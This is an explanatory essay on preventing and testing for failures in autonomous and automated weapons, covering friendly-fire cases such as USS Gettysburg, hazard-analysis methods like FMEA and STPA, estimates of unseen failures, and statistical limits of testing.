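On 14 July 2006, early in Israel's war with Hezbollah, an anti-ship missile launched from the Lebanese coast hit the Israeli corvette *Hanit* and killed four sailors. The ship carried a Phalanx gun and Barak interceptor missiles, but neither fired.

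Israeli press accounts of the navy's inquiry give two main reasons. Naval intelligence had not warned the crew that Hezbollah might have such a missile, and an officer had switched off part of the ship's defences without telling the captain. Israeli aircraft were constantly flying in the area, and an automatic mode could have endangered them. It is less clear how much that risk influenced the officer's decision, because Israel has released only some of the findings.

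On both the *Stark* and the *Hanit*, the restriction made more sense if a missile attack was very unlikely. Suppose automatic mode would accidentally shoot down a friendly helicopter with two people aboard on one night in 1,000, an expected 0.002 deaths a night. Suppose also that a missile attack would kill 30 sailors, and that automatic mode would prevent those deaths half the time. If such an attack happens on one night in 10,000, automatic mode saves an expected 0.0015 lives a night, so leaving it off is slightly better. If the true rate is one in 1,000, automatic mode saves 0.015, and leaving it off loses more than seven times as many lives as it saves. The numbers are invented, but the example shows that the best setting can depend on an intelligence estimate that the console operators have no way to check.

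### USS Gettysburg

On 22 December 2024, the American cruiser *Gettysburg* fired two missiles at two US Navy F/A-18s that were returning to the aircraft carrier *Harry S. Truman* in the Red Sea. The first missile destroyed a jet after its crew had ejected. The second passed one or two plane-lengths behind the other jet. The strike group had been defending itself against drones and missiles from the Houthis in Yemen, and the cruiser's crew mistook the jets for anti-ship missiles.

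The ship's captain decided to fire, and the Navy's investigators called that decision "neither reasonable nor prudent", according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025). But several of the instruments that should have informed the decision were faulty.

The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* quotes the investigation's list of equipment problems. Link 16, the data link through which ships and aircraft share their positions, had failed repeatedly in the days and hours before the shootdown. The IFF system sometimes displayed old data or did not match replies to the right radar tracks. The ship had also reduced its radar coverage while its helicopter landed, and the radar on the early-warning aircraft overhead had problems. Some of the IFF problems came from faults in Aegis, the software that runs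 the ship's air defences, and affected other ships too.

Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* (2025) cites an account in which the identification systems broke down an average of 11 times a day. If the breakdowns came at random, there would be a 94% chance of at least one during a six-hour watch. When the systems fail this often, a missing IFF reply is much weaker evidence than usual that a contact is hostile. In the earlier example, silence was 100 times as likely from a missile as from a friendly aircraft. If a faulty system loses 20% of friendly replies, silence is only five times as likely from a missile.

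The crew could have allowed for this if they had known. But according to The War Zone, the people on watch did not know that IFF was not working, because reports of the failures had not gone up the chain of command properly. According to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), investigators described the crew's assumption that IFF and Link 16 were working properly as "expectation and false belief". The crew also thought that all friendly aircraft had landed, and labelled the two jets "unknown".

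Other people could have intervened. Someone called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us," but the strike group's battle watch captain did not order a cease-fire for almost five minutes. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) blames too little joint training, poor cohesion in the group and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser, meaning subordinates did not challenge its captain firmly enough. The *Gettysburg* had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the group.

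It is hard to say which of these problems was decisive. A working IFF system would probably have identified the jets as friendly. But the investigators concluded that the decision to shoot was wrong given all the information available to the captain, so the equipment faults don't fully explain it.

The Navy relieved the captain about a month later. Officials told The War Zone that the Navy had since spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis software and had started 15 training initiatives for crews. However, even good equipment will break down at sea, and public accounts contain little about how the next watch will learn which of its instruments have stopped working. A senior official told Breaking Defense that the Navy could not be fully confident it had addressed everything that might happen.

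### Uncrewed boats in US Navy tests

Accidents with uncrewed boats in 2025 raise a different problem. A safe response for one machine can create a hazard for others. The accidents happened during tests. Most of what is known about them comes from journalists' sources, so their causes are less certain than those found by the formal inquiries.

In November 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported on a Navy test off California that May. More than a dozen boats rejected the commands they received and automatically went idle. This fail-safe worked as designed, but it left the boats drifting, and sailors had to tow them back. Navy personnel warned that the failures could put lives at risk.

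Reuters reported in August 2025 that another uncrewed craft had suddenly accelerated while a support boat was towing it. The support boat capsized, and its captain was thrown into the water but rescued. A switch that physically disconnects the craft's engine during towing would address this fault much more directly than better navigation software.

In July, one boat stalled during a demonstration off California. While officials were trying to fix the software, a second boat ran into its side, went over its deck and landed back in the water. Reuters' sources blamed the Navy's recent accidents on software failures and human error, including poor communication between the boats' onboard systems and the separate software that steered them. Reuters' report does not establish whether the first boat stopped because of a built-in safety response. If it did, the response was incomplete, because stopping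 is safe only if nearby boats can detect and avoid a stationary vessel. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which had acquired the technology for the test, paused an almost $20 million contract with L3Harris, one of the companies that supplied the autonomy software.

### Did the measures match the causes?

Somebody knew about most of the important faults before the accidents, but that knowledge often didn't reach the people who had to act on it. The Army knew from exercises that IFF was unreliable, yet it trained Patriot crews to trust the system. Sailors on the *Gettysburg* had seen IFF fail many times, but the team on duty that night thought it was working. The Tornado's crew had a procedure for flying without IFF, but they couldn't benefit from it because they didn't know their transponder wasn't working.

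The measures also tended to restrict firing, although the fault lay in identification. Putting the Patriot launchers on standby is the clearest example. Leaving a Phalanx out of automatic mode addresses the danger of shooting friendly aircraft, but it relies on an attentive operator, which the *Stark* didn't have. Tighter criteria for identifying missiles and a cockpit warning for a dead transponder better address what went wrong in 2003. But they take longer than changing a setting, which is probably why commanders put the launchers on standby first.

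Several safety measures shifted risk to other people. Keeping the *Stark*'s Phalanx out of automatic mode protected pilots but put the ship's crew at greater risk. The Air Force's restrictions on Patriots similarly shifted risk to troops on the ground, and sailors faced danger when they had to fetch idle boats.

The response to the attack on the *Stark* may have increased the risk of firing on the wrong target. On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser *Vincennes* mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacking fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people aboard. In the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), the chairman listed the *Stark* among the events in the "local context". Commanders who had seen a ship burn because its crew waited would plausibly be quicker to fire. But the *Vincennes* was also fighting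 Iranian gunboats at the time, and its crew misread their data, so the contribution of the *Stark* is uncertain.

### What the public record leaves out

These cases are not a representative sample, because militaries publish few of their failures, and usually only when someone has died or an expensive aircraft has been lost in a way that is hard to hide. The public record of these cases is also incomplete. The full Defense Science Board report on the Patriot is classified, and the Navy redacted many of the *Gettysburg* investigation's conclusions. The missing parts may well include the technical details that would show whether a measure could have worked.

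Published accounts of successes are even rarer. If a crew keeps a Phalanx in manual and so avoids shooting down a helicopter, there is usually no accident to investigate, and perhaps nobody knows how close the crew came to one. A record of disasters will therefore make restrictions like the *Stark*'s look worse than they are. It also cannot show whether automatic modes cause more accidents than people would without them. New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* cites estimates that friendly fire can account for up to 20% of wartime casualties, and most of those have nothing to do with automation.

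The Patriot is a partial exception because its successes and failures in Iraq are both public. It engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and the Defense Science Board judged eight of those engagements successful and the ninth probably successful. Its two wrongful engagements were about one for every 20,000 coalition sorties, but they were two of its 11 engagements in the war. For most other weapons, the public has neither the number of engagements nor the number of friendly aircraft that passed safely, so nobody outside the military can calculate either rate.

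## Choosing measures when the list of failures is incomplete

An accident reveals at least one fault that a military can work on. Before an accident, engineers have to predict what could go wrong, and they mostly choose measures against the failures they have managed to list.

### Two ways to list hazards

In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers divide the machine into components, list the ways each one can fail, and trace how each failure affects the whole machine. They usually score each failure for severity, likelihood and how hard it is to detect, then deal with the highest-scoring failures first.

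System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) starts from the losses that people want to prevent. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, describe four steps:

1. Analysts define the losses, such as deaths, and the hazards, which are states of the whole system that would lead to a loss in the worst surroundings.
2. They draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what gives commands to whom and what feedback comes back. It includes people and organisations as well as software.
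3. They ask how each command could be unsafe. There are four ways: not giving it when it is needed, giving it when it is dangerous, giving it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, and stopping it too soon or continuing it too long.
4. They look for reasons why each unsafe command might occur, such as false feedback, a mistaken requirement or a broken part.

The main argument for STPA is that accidents can happen when nothing has broken. In one of the handbook's examples, a US Navy pilot following a test plan aimed at the aircraft in front and tried to fire a dummy missile. Apparently nobody knew that the software would substitute another missile if the chosen one was badly placed. An antenna stood between the dummy and the target, so the software fired a live missile instead. Analysts looking only for components that could break would have had no reason to list this accident.

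### A drone that loses its position signal

Suppose a loitering munition searches an area 4 km on each side. It finds its position with a satellite receiver, and an operator can cancel an attack by radio. Part of an FMEA might look like this:

| Component | Failure | Effect | Possible measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite receiver | Gives no position | The drone cannot tell where it is | Circle until the signal returns |
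| Radio | Receives nothing | The operator cannot cancel an attack | Disarm after five minutes without contact |
| Steering motor | Jams | The drone cannot hold a circle | Disarm and cut the engine |

STPA would examine the commands "circle" and "attack":

| Unsafe command | How it could happen |
|---|---|
| The drone does not circle after losing its position | The software treats the last known position as current |
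| The drone attacks outside the permitted area | The receiver works, but the signal is false |
| The drone attacks too late | It chooses a target, loses the signal, circles for 20 minutes and then resumes the attack, although civilians have arrived |
| The drone circles for too long | It holds a fixed bank angle, so a wind of 5 m/s carries it 6 km in 20 minutes |

FMEA identifies the dead receiver and leads to a sensible response. But engineers who study one part at a time can easily overlook the dangers of that response, which appear in the last two rows of the STPA table. A careful FMEA could still identify the false signal if someone listed "gives a wrong position" as a way for the receiver to fail.

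STPA does not estimate how often receivers fail, so it is less useful for deciding which fault to fix first. It can also miss physical causes. Leveson and Thomas acknowledge that a control structure does not usually show which parts are close together, so analysts might not notice that a hot battery sits next to the receiver. Both methods will probably miss a hazard that involves somebody outside the analysis, such as a neighbouring unit that flies its own drones at the same height.

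The list also depends on what the analysts think is worth protecting. *A Systems Approach for Eliciting Mission-Centric Security Requirements* (2017), which analyses a small tactical drone, gives little weight to losing the drone. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network* (2022) covers a flight test of an aircraft controlled by a neural network. It takes three hazards from earlier studies and adds two more because the flight was meant to collect data. These choices seem reasonable, but another team might have produced a different list.

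Some evidence suggests that STPA finds more than older methods. In *A controlled experiment for the empirical evaluation of safety analysis techniques* (2016), participants who used STPA were on average 12% more effective than those who used FMEA, but took 22 minutes longer. Leveson and Thomas write that STPA found everything the older methods found in every comparison, along with many more causes, and cost much less. However, Leveson developed STPA, and the extra time in the experiment contradicts the claim of lower cost, at least for a short exercise.

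Reviewers can also check an analysis for gaps. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) proposes a formal structure for STPA's fourth step, partly for this purpose. Reviewers can find a branch of the diagram that the analysts skipped, but they are much less likely to find something the diagram left out.

### Failures between people and machines

Some failures occur when information passes between a person and a machine. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) proposes a way to look for them early in a design. Analysts draw a diagram of what the human and the machine each do, and mark every point where one passes information to the other. They apply a general list of failure types to each point, adapting the list to the system. Finally, they trace each failure's causes backwards through the diagram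 and its effects forwards.

The general list consists of questions, which the researchers group into "lenses". One lens covers whether people intend to use the machine's output as its designer meant them to. Another covers whether errors in the output follow a pattern, whether a small change in the input causes a large change in the output, and whether performance declines gradually or collapses near the edge of the design conditions.

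Their example is an imaginary airport where software recommends how to fit an unplanned landing into the queue. They based it on a December 2023 incident in which a busy air traffic controller missed a chance to bring in an aircraft sooner after its crew declared a fuel emergency. One failure on their list is a recommendation that the controller cannot understand in time. If this happens repeatedly, the controller may start to ignore the software or accept its recommendations without understanding them. An operator with 20 seconds to veto a weapon's choice of target would face much the same problem.

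FMEA of the software alone would probably miss this, because the recommendation might be correct. But Larwood and colleagues say their method is not exhaustive and should not replace established methods. They also tried it only on an invented system, so it is unclear how many real failures it would find.

### Why no list is complete

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in 1984 that systems that are both complex and tightly coupled will have serious accidents however carefully people design and run them. UNIDIR's *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016) applies this theory to weapons. In a complex system, parts affect one another through connections nobody has noticed. Tight coupling means there is no slack, so a change in one part immediately affects the next. Small faults can then combine faster than operators can understand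 them. During the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, operators disbelieved some of their instruments because the readings did not fit their idea of how the plant could behave.

UNIDIR expects at least some autonomous weapons to be complex and tightly coupled. It also warns that backups, which add connections, can cause accidents.

Other researchers are more optimistic. They point to organisations such as air traffic control centres and aircraft-carrier crews, which have fewer accidents than expected for such dangerous work. They credit this to good management, constant training and learning from mistakes. UNIDIR doubts that a careful culture among operators is enough when the weapon works largely out of their sight and an enemy is trying to make it fail.

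The two views are more compatible than they look, because Perrow predicted that accidents would happen, not how often, and a well-run organisation could have them much less often than a careless one. The theory is also hard to test, because there is no agreed measure of complexity or coupling, and a system that has had no accidents may still have one later. Still, it gives designers a reason to prefer measures that add slack, such as a delay before firing, over measures that add parts, although missile defences can delay only briefly.

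*Expecting the Unexpected* (Marron, Limonad and colleagues, 2020) gives more direct reasons why an autonomous system will always meet events its developers did not predict. People invent new objects after the system enters service. Developers leave out unlikely events to save time and money, and users take the system to places the developers never considered. Events can combine in too many ways to analyse, and attackers look for weaknesses the developers did not prepare for.

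The number of possible scenes would be enough on its own to keep the list of failures incomplete. If a scene has 20 features that can each be present or absent, such as rain, smoke or a parked bus, there are about a million possible scenes, and testing them all at one a minute would take about two years. With 30 features, it would take about 2,000 years.

A new combination of familiar features can matter. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman compares a pedestrian who rests a hand on the pole of a stop sign with a construction worker who holds up a stop sign on a pole. Both scenes contain a person, a pole and a sign. A self-driving car should stop for the pedestrian, let them cross, and then drive on, but it should wait for the construction worker to turn the sign around.

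These arguments show that the list will be incomplete, but not that the gaps are large. Most of the million scenes probably make no difference to a particular weapon. To choose measures, a military needs to know how often the missing failures will occur and how much harm they will do.

### How many surprises were knowable?

Browning argues in *Looking in the right places to identify "unknown unknowns" in projects* that many surprises, perhaps most, were knowable in advance. Investigations of catastrophes such as the space shuttle disasters often find that someone on the project knew a crucial fact that never reached the people in charge.

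UNIDIR also cites the loss of two shuttles, but as evidence that disasters happen despite careful design and management. The disagreement matters because the two explanations call for different measures. If the problem was an interaction that nobody could have noticed, a simpler design would probably help most. If an engineer knew about the danger, the organisation needed a better way to pass on bad news. The second explanation better fits the *Gettysburg*, where sailors had seen the identification system fail many times.

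Browning divides a project into six parts, including its goals, people and surroundings, and lists six conditions that make surprises more likely, such as rapid change and a habit of punishing people who report problems. Checking each part for each condition gives 36 places to look. Ways to search them include using checklists from past projects, holding long interviews with the people involved, and rewarding people for reporting bad news.

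Marron and colleagues suggest imagining the system in a more difficult setting, then asking which of the new problems could also occur in the planned one. For example, they imagine moving a self-driving car from a quiet suburb to a medieval alley full of tourists. Analysts who expect to use a weapon over empty desert could imagine it over a town on market day, and might then realise that traders cross the desert to reach the market.

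One reader objected to Browning's argument, saying that people tend to see past events as predictable simply because they happened. Browning agreed that this is a danger, but replied that in many cases somebody knew the important facts at the time.

The same objection applies to some of the evidence for better search. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) reports that two Google engineers, working part-time for five months, used STPA to find defects in the company's services. They judged that doing the analysis at the start would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. That is impressive for so little work, but they made the judgment in hindsight. In a fairer test, analysts examine a system that has had an accident they haven't been told about. Leveson and Thomas report that in some such tests, only the analysts using STPA found the cause.

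A better search for possible failures therefore seems worth the effort, but a thorough team will produce a longer list, and officials may think this means the weapon is more dangerous. Browning asks students which of two similar projects is riskier, one with 100 listed risks or one with none, and says that many managers seem to wrongly pick the one with 100.

It is also hard to know when to stop looking. Browning suggests that a team might stop once a reasonable search of all 36 places finds nothing, but should continue if it keeps finding things. This idea has a more precise version in statistics.

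### Estimating what is missing

The Good–Turing rule comes from the wartime codebreaking of Alan Turing and I. J. Good. It estimates the chance of meeting something new from the number of things that have appeared exactly once:

Chance that the next mission brings an unseen type of failure ≈ *N*₁ / *n*

Here *n* is the number of missions so far and *N*₁ is the number of failure types that have occurred in exactly one of them. To see why this works, suppose type *i* has probability *p*<sub>i</sub> of occurring in any mission. The chance that it occurs exactly once in *n* missions is *np*<sub>i</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>i</sub>)^(*n* − 1). Adding this up over all types gives the expected value of *N*₁, and dividing by *n* gives

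Expected *N*₁ / *n* = Σ *p*<sub>i</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>i</sub>)^(*n* − 1)

Type *i* is a surprise in the next mission if it was absent from the first *n* missions and then occurs, which has probability *p*<sub>i</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>i</sub>)^*n*. Summing over all types gives almost the same expression, except that each term has an extra factor of (1 − *p*<sub>i</sub>), which is close to 1 for rare failures. We can therefore use the rule without listing the unseen types or guessing how many there are.

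Suppose a force has flown 2,000 missions and seen 14 types of failure exactly once each. The chance of a failure of an unseen type is about 14 / 2,000, or 0.7% per mission. Over the next 500 missions, the force should expect about 3.5 failures of types not on its list, even if engineers fix every known fault without creating new ones. The chance of having no such failures in those missions is about 3%. These figures are rough because luck affects how many types occur exactly once. The true rate could easily be anywhere between 0.3% and 1.1% per mission.

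The estimate can change which measure looks best. Each of the two weapons in the table has had 60 failures in 2,000 missions, a rate of 3%. Engineers can either fix every type of failure they have seen or halve the number of objects the weapon examines. The last column assumes that examining half as many objects also halves the rate of every type of failure.

| | Failures of types seen more than once | Types seen once | Failure rate after fixing all known types | Failure rate after halving exposure |
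|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapon A | 46 | 14 | 0.7% | 1.5% |
| Weapon B | 15 | 45 | 2.25% | 1.5% |

For weapon A, fixing the known faults is better. For weapon B, fixing them removes only a quarter of the risk, and a smaller search area would remove more. Engineers who looked only at their list of known failures would choose the fixes for both weapons, because the fixes eliminate every failure on it.

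Koopman (2018), in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, gives a more extreme example. Two self-driving cars each average one dangerous surprise per million miles. The first car has 100 types of surprise, each occurring once per 100 million miles. After a billion miles of testing, its engineers have seen each type about ten times and can fix them all. The second car has 100,000 types, each a thousand times rarer. The same testing reveals only 1% of them, and fixing those raises the average distance between surprises from 1 million miles to 1.01 million. The Good–Turing rule would distinguish the cars by the number of types seen only once, which would be almost none for the first car and about 990 for the second.

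The rule counts a harmless glitch and a massacre equally, and it leaves out failures that nobody noticed. The result also depends on what engineers count as a type of failure. If they record "mistook radiators for people at noon" and "mistook radiators for people at dusk" separately, *N*₁ goes up.

A more serious problem is that the rule works only if future missions are like past ones. Suppose the 2,000 missions took place over desert, but 100 of the next 500 will be over woodland, where the true chance of a previously unseen failure is 5% per mission. The expected number of unseen failures is then 2.8 over the desert and 5 over the woodland, or 7.8 instead of 3.5. Nobody could tell this from the desert missions alone. A major software update causes a similar problem because it can change how likely every failure is.

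The estimate does not hold if an enemy chooses the conditions. A failure that occurs by chance in one mission in a million adds almost nothing to the expected number of surprises, but an enemy who learned how to cause it could do so on every mission.

### Measures that treat a symptom

Even after engineers have found a fault, they may choose a measure that addresses only its most visible effect. Leveson and Thomas describe a flight simulator at the University of Graz whose brake pedals kept breaking, although identical pedals in real aircraft did not. The simulator did not reproduce the slight dip of the nose as an aircraft stops, so pilots pressed harder and longer than they needed to. Changing the software so that pilots could feel the stop was better than the obvious fix, stronger pedals.

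Putting the Patriot launchers on standby in 2003 was a partial fix of this sort, because it delayed firing without improving identification. A recent software update to more than 3,000 Waymo robotaxis may be another. It followed cases in which cars that had stopped for a school bus set off again while its lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a filing with the US road-safety regulator.

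In January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and prompted a remote human assistant to say whether the bus had active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus was loading students, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Nobody was hit. An update that changed only how the car itself recognises school buses could not have prevented this, because the assistant made the mistake. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, so passing it was not unique to robotaxis.

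Accident investigators have not yet determined the cause. In November 2026, the regulator began to examine whether the update had worked, because most of the violations happened after Waymo installed it, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo says it has improved the cars' behaviour and has received no citations since March. Koopman suggests that when one neural network handles the whole task of driving, engineers may also struggle to work out which new training data would correct a recurring error.

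An operating constraint can give engineers time to find the cause of a failure. NHTSA (2026) reports that Waymo, after finding that its cars might drive into standing water on faster roads, tightened the weather limits on their use and updated their maps while it developed a permanent remedy. This is sensible as long as the company keeps working on the remedy. A military under less scrutiny might leave the temporary limit in place and treat the problem as solved.

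### Measures that interact

Each new measure can also change how the existing ones work. In the drone example, FMEA led to two measures. The drone circles if it loses its position, and it disarms after five minutes without radio contact. Each makes sense alone, but if jamming blocks both signals, the drone circles, disarms, drifts several kilometres downwind and comes down with an unexploded warhead. It might land in a village that the planners had kept outside the search area.

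Aviation has had accidents of this kind. Reverse thrust slows an aircraft on the runway but is dangerous in flight, so software blocks it until sensors indicate that the aircraft has landed. Leveson and Thomas describe a Tupolev that touched down softly in a crosswind in Moscow in 2012. The switches that detect weight on the wheels did not activate, so the reversers did not deploy. The pilots expected the reversers to work and increased engine power to stop sooner. This pushed the aircraft forward, and it hit an embankment.

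The number of possible interactions grows quickly with the number of settings. A weapon with 12 settings has 12 × 11 / 2 = 66 pairs of settings and 12 × 11 × 10 / 6 = 220 groups of three. If each setting can only be on or off, there are 4,096 combinations. A thirteenth setting adds 12 pairs and 66 groups of three, and doubles the number of combinations.

One test of a system with 12 settings covers 66 pairs of settings, so engineers do not need a separate test for every pair. If each setting is either on or off, seven well-chosen tests can try every pair in all four of its combinations. These tests should reveal a pair that always causes trouble, provided they include the right surroundings. They would probably miss a pair that causes trouble once in 1,000 missions, and showing that such a failure is rare takes far more tests. They also leave out many combinations of three settings.

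A force therefore has good reason to use few measures and to remove those it no longer needs. Removing a setting can be difficult because, years later, nobody may remember which accident it was meant to prevent or which other settings depend on it.

### Opponents who adapt

Opponents who see a weapon often enough may notice its fixed limits and change their behaviour. The limits then lead to more missed targets than they did in testing, which gives commanders another reason to loosen them.

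For this reason, UNIDIR points out that commanders may not want their own weapons to be too predictable. But users have to predict what a weapon will do to judge whether an attack is lawful, and friendly forces and civilians are safer around a weapon that behaves consistently. Making its behaviour random would therefore be a poor solution.

It is better to choose measures that still protect people after the opponent has learned about them. A timer that disarms a lost munition protects a farmer who later finds it, even if the enemy knows about the timer. A target criterion that works only while opponents behave as they did in testing can fail once they change their behavior. A force that relies on such a criterion needs to keep checking whether it still works, and results from the first months of a war may overstate how well it works because opponents have had little time to adapt.

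Some adaptations also endanger the people a limit is supposed to protect. If a weapon avoids places where civilians gather, an opponent may move closer to those places. The law of war forbids using civilians as shields, but planners still have to allow for this when they choose the limit.

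## Verifying that a measure works

If engineers set a minimum target speed for the munition that mistakes trees for people, testers have to find out whether it still attacks trees and whether it is now safe enough to use. A few days on a test range can often show whether it still attacks trees, but even years of testing may not show whether it is safe enough overall.

### Testing against a known failure

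Testers who know about a failure can try to provoke it. Suppose that before its setting was changed, the munition selected a tree as its target in 20% of passes over woodland. If the new setting made no difference, the chance of 30 passes in a row without this error would be 0.8³⁰, or about 0.1%. Thirty passes without the error would therefore be good evidence that the new setting helps.

These tests may still make the measure look more effective than it is. The software calculates an object's speed from its position in successive images, so an error in the drone's estimate of its own movement can make a tree seem to move, and branches do move in a gale. Thirty passes on a calm day with a good satellite signal would include neither problem. Good testers try to defeat the measure, for example by flying in strong wind and feeding the drone slightly false positions. They also check the setting's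 side effects, such as how many slow targets the munition now ignores.

CNAS (2025), an American think tank, points out that technical measures of performance may not correlate directly with performance in operations. For example, a software change might remove 90% of the cases in which the classifier labels a tree as a person without preventing any wrongful attacks, if the removed labels all had scores too low to trigger one.

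Overall safety is harder to test because it depends on every way the munition can fail, including ways nobody has listed. Testers cannot deliberately recreate the conditions for a failure they don't know about, so they can only run many trials in realistic conditions and count the failures.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails with probability *p* in each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

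(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3 / *n*

If a system completes *n* independent trials without a failure, testers can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 clean trials, the bound is 1%. To show that a system fails less than once in 10,000 trials, testers need about 30,000 clean ones. If one trial fails, they need about 47,000 trials in total, because the chance of at most one failure, which is about e^(−*np*)(1 + *np*) for a failure rate *p*, falls to 5% when *np* is about 4.74. With two failures, they need about 63,000.

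A system with a true failure rate of 1 in 100,000, ten times better than required, still has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 30,000 trials. After one failure, the testers would have to run another 17,000 trials.

Most live testing cannot reach these numbers. At 20 flights a day, 30,000 flights take more than four years. The designers of Auto GCAS, the F-16's anti-collision system, completed about 1,600 automatic recoveries in one series of tests. Even if every one had succeeded, the upper bound on the failure rate would still have been about 1 in 530. The Department of Defense guidebook on autonomous systems acknowledges that complete testing before deployment is often impossible, and that many failures with severe consequences are very rare.

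The trials also have to be independent. If testers fly 100 passes over each of 300 sites, and the site determines whether the munition makes a mistake, they have in effect run 300 trials, not 30,000, and the bound is 1% instead of 0.01%.

Finally, the trials have to resemble real use. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which covers operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, requires testers to use data that share no examples with the training data and to withhold those data from the developers. The data must also include examples unlike those in training. These rules stop developers from tuning a system to the test, but the test still cannot include a scene that nobody thought to collect or create.

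### Retesting after a change

A clean record belongs to the version that earned it. How much of the record survives a change depends on what engineers changed.

Raising a confidence threshold is one of the easier measures to verify. If engineers kept the scores from earlier trials, they can work out which objects the munition would have attacked under the stricter threshold, and the change cannot add an attack on any object in those images. But a munition that does not attack one object flies on and encounters others, which the old recordings do not show. Lowering the threshold is worse because it adds attacks that nobody has examined.

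Retraining a neural network can change its response to any image. A network retrained to ignore trees may also start to ignore camouflaged vehicles or mistake something else for a person. The manual notes that training on the same data can produce different models, so repeating the process may not reproduce the network that testers approved.

Frequent updates therefore limit how much testers can show. Suppose a force updates a weapon every month and runs 3,000 trials on each version without a failure. After a year it has 36,000 clean trials, but only 3,000 on the current version. If the older trials count fully, the bound on the failure rate is 1 in 12,000. If they don't count at all, it is 1 in 1,000. The guidebook recommends Bayesian statistics, which let testers give earlier results some weight. If each older trial counts for a tenth of a new one, the bound is 1 in 2,100. However, that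 bound depends on the choice of one-tenth, which is a judgment about how similar the versions are.

Regression testing, in which testers rerun old tests on a new version, takes little effort when a computer can do it. It can reveal abilities the system has lost. But repeated tuning can overfit the system to those tests, which is probably one reason the manual calls for the independent test data to grow over time.

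According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), the Pentagon's directive requires new testing when a system's operating state changes, for example through machine learning. Thorough retesting would be almost impossible for a weapon that learns during missions. The guidebook calls test results for such systems a snapshot. Its example is a vehicle that gets stuck on fallen branches, learns to avoid brown surfaces, and might then avoid safe brown ground. Freezing the network before launch avoids this problem, but the test evidence can still go out of date as the battlefield changes. The manual requires a plan to monitor the surroundings for changes that call for new tests.

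### Covering combinations of conditions

Testers cannot examine every situation. The guidebook lists factors that vary, including cloud, wind, sun angle, vegetation, pedestrians, wildlife and enemy actions, and estimates that their combinations could easily number in the billions or trillions.

Even ten conditions with five levels each give 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 combinations.

Pairwise designs, like the seven tests that covered every pair of a weapon's 12 settings, make this manageable. For example, three conditions with two levels each have eight combinations, but four runs are enough to cover every pair:

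| Run | Light | Ground | Jamming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Day | Desert | Off |
| 2 | Day | Woodland | On |
| 3 | Night | Desert | On |
| 4 | Night | Woodland | Off |

Any two columns contain all four combinations of their levels. If the weapon always fails at night under jamming, run 3 will show the failure. But no run combines night, woodland and jamming, so the test will miss a failure that occurs only when all three are present.

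Ten conditions at five levels each form 45 pairs, and each pair has 25 combinations of levels, for a total of 1,125. Each run covers 45 of these combinations, one for each pair. A design needs at least 25 runs to cover all the combinations for any one pair, and 50 runs are enough to cover every pair's combinations twice. Those 50 runs take a few days of flying, while testing every combination of all ten conditions would take nearly ten million runs.

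Pairwise testing saves runs but can miss failures. There are 15,000 combinations of three conditions, and each run covers 120, so 50 runs cover at most 40% of them. If a pair of conditions makes the weapon fail in only one in ten of the runs that include it, two such runs will miss the failure 81% of the time. Pairwise tests can also miss failures between the chosen levels. If the testers chose sun elevations of 0, 20, 40, 60 and 80 degrees, they could miss a failure that occurs only at 12 degrees. The tests also leave out any condition that is not on the list. The manual claims only that combinatorial testing, the family of methods that includes pairwise designs, enables "pseudo-exhaustive" testing.

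Pairwise designs are for finding failures, not for estimating how often they occur. Rare combinations appear in them as often as common ones, so testers can't apply the rule of three to 50 clean runs and conclude that the weapon fails in less than 6% of missions. A good test programme therefore needs both pairwise trials and trials in which each condition occurs as often as it does in use, so that testers can also estimate the failure rate.

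The guidebook suggests that testers with a limited budget begin with large batches of cheap tests on single components, such as the target detector and its camera, to find where performance starts to break down. They then run the expensive live tests near those limits, because they learn little from a test that the system will obviously pass or fail. This is a sensible way to find faults, but testers could miss a failure that occurs far from those limits, under conditions they assume are easy.

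### What simulation adds

Simulation allows far more trials than a test range. One computer simulating a 20-minute mission at 100 times normal speed can complete 30,000 missions in about 100 hours. The guidebook envisages simulations of trillions of scenarios. Simulators can also include scenes that nobody could safely stage, such as a bus full of people driving past a tank as the munition dives. But some control software works properly only at normal speed, and at that speed the same 30,000 missions would take one computer more than a year.

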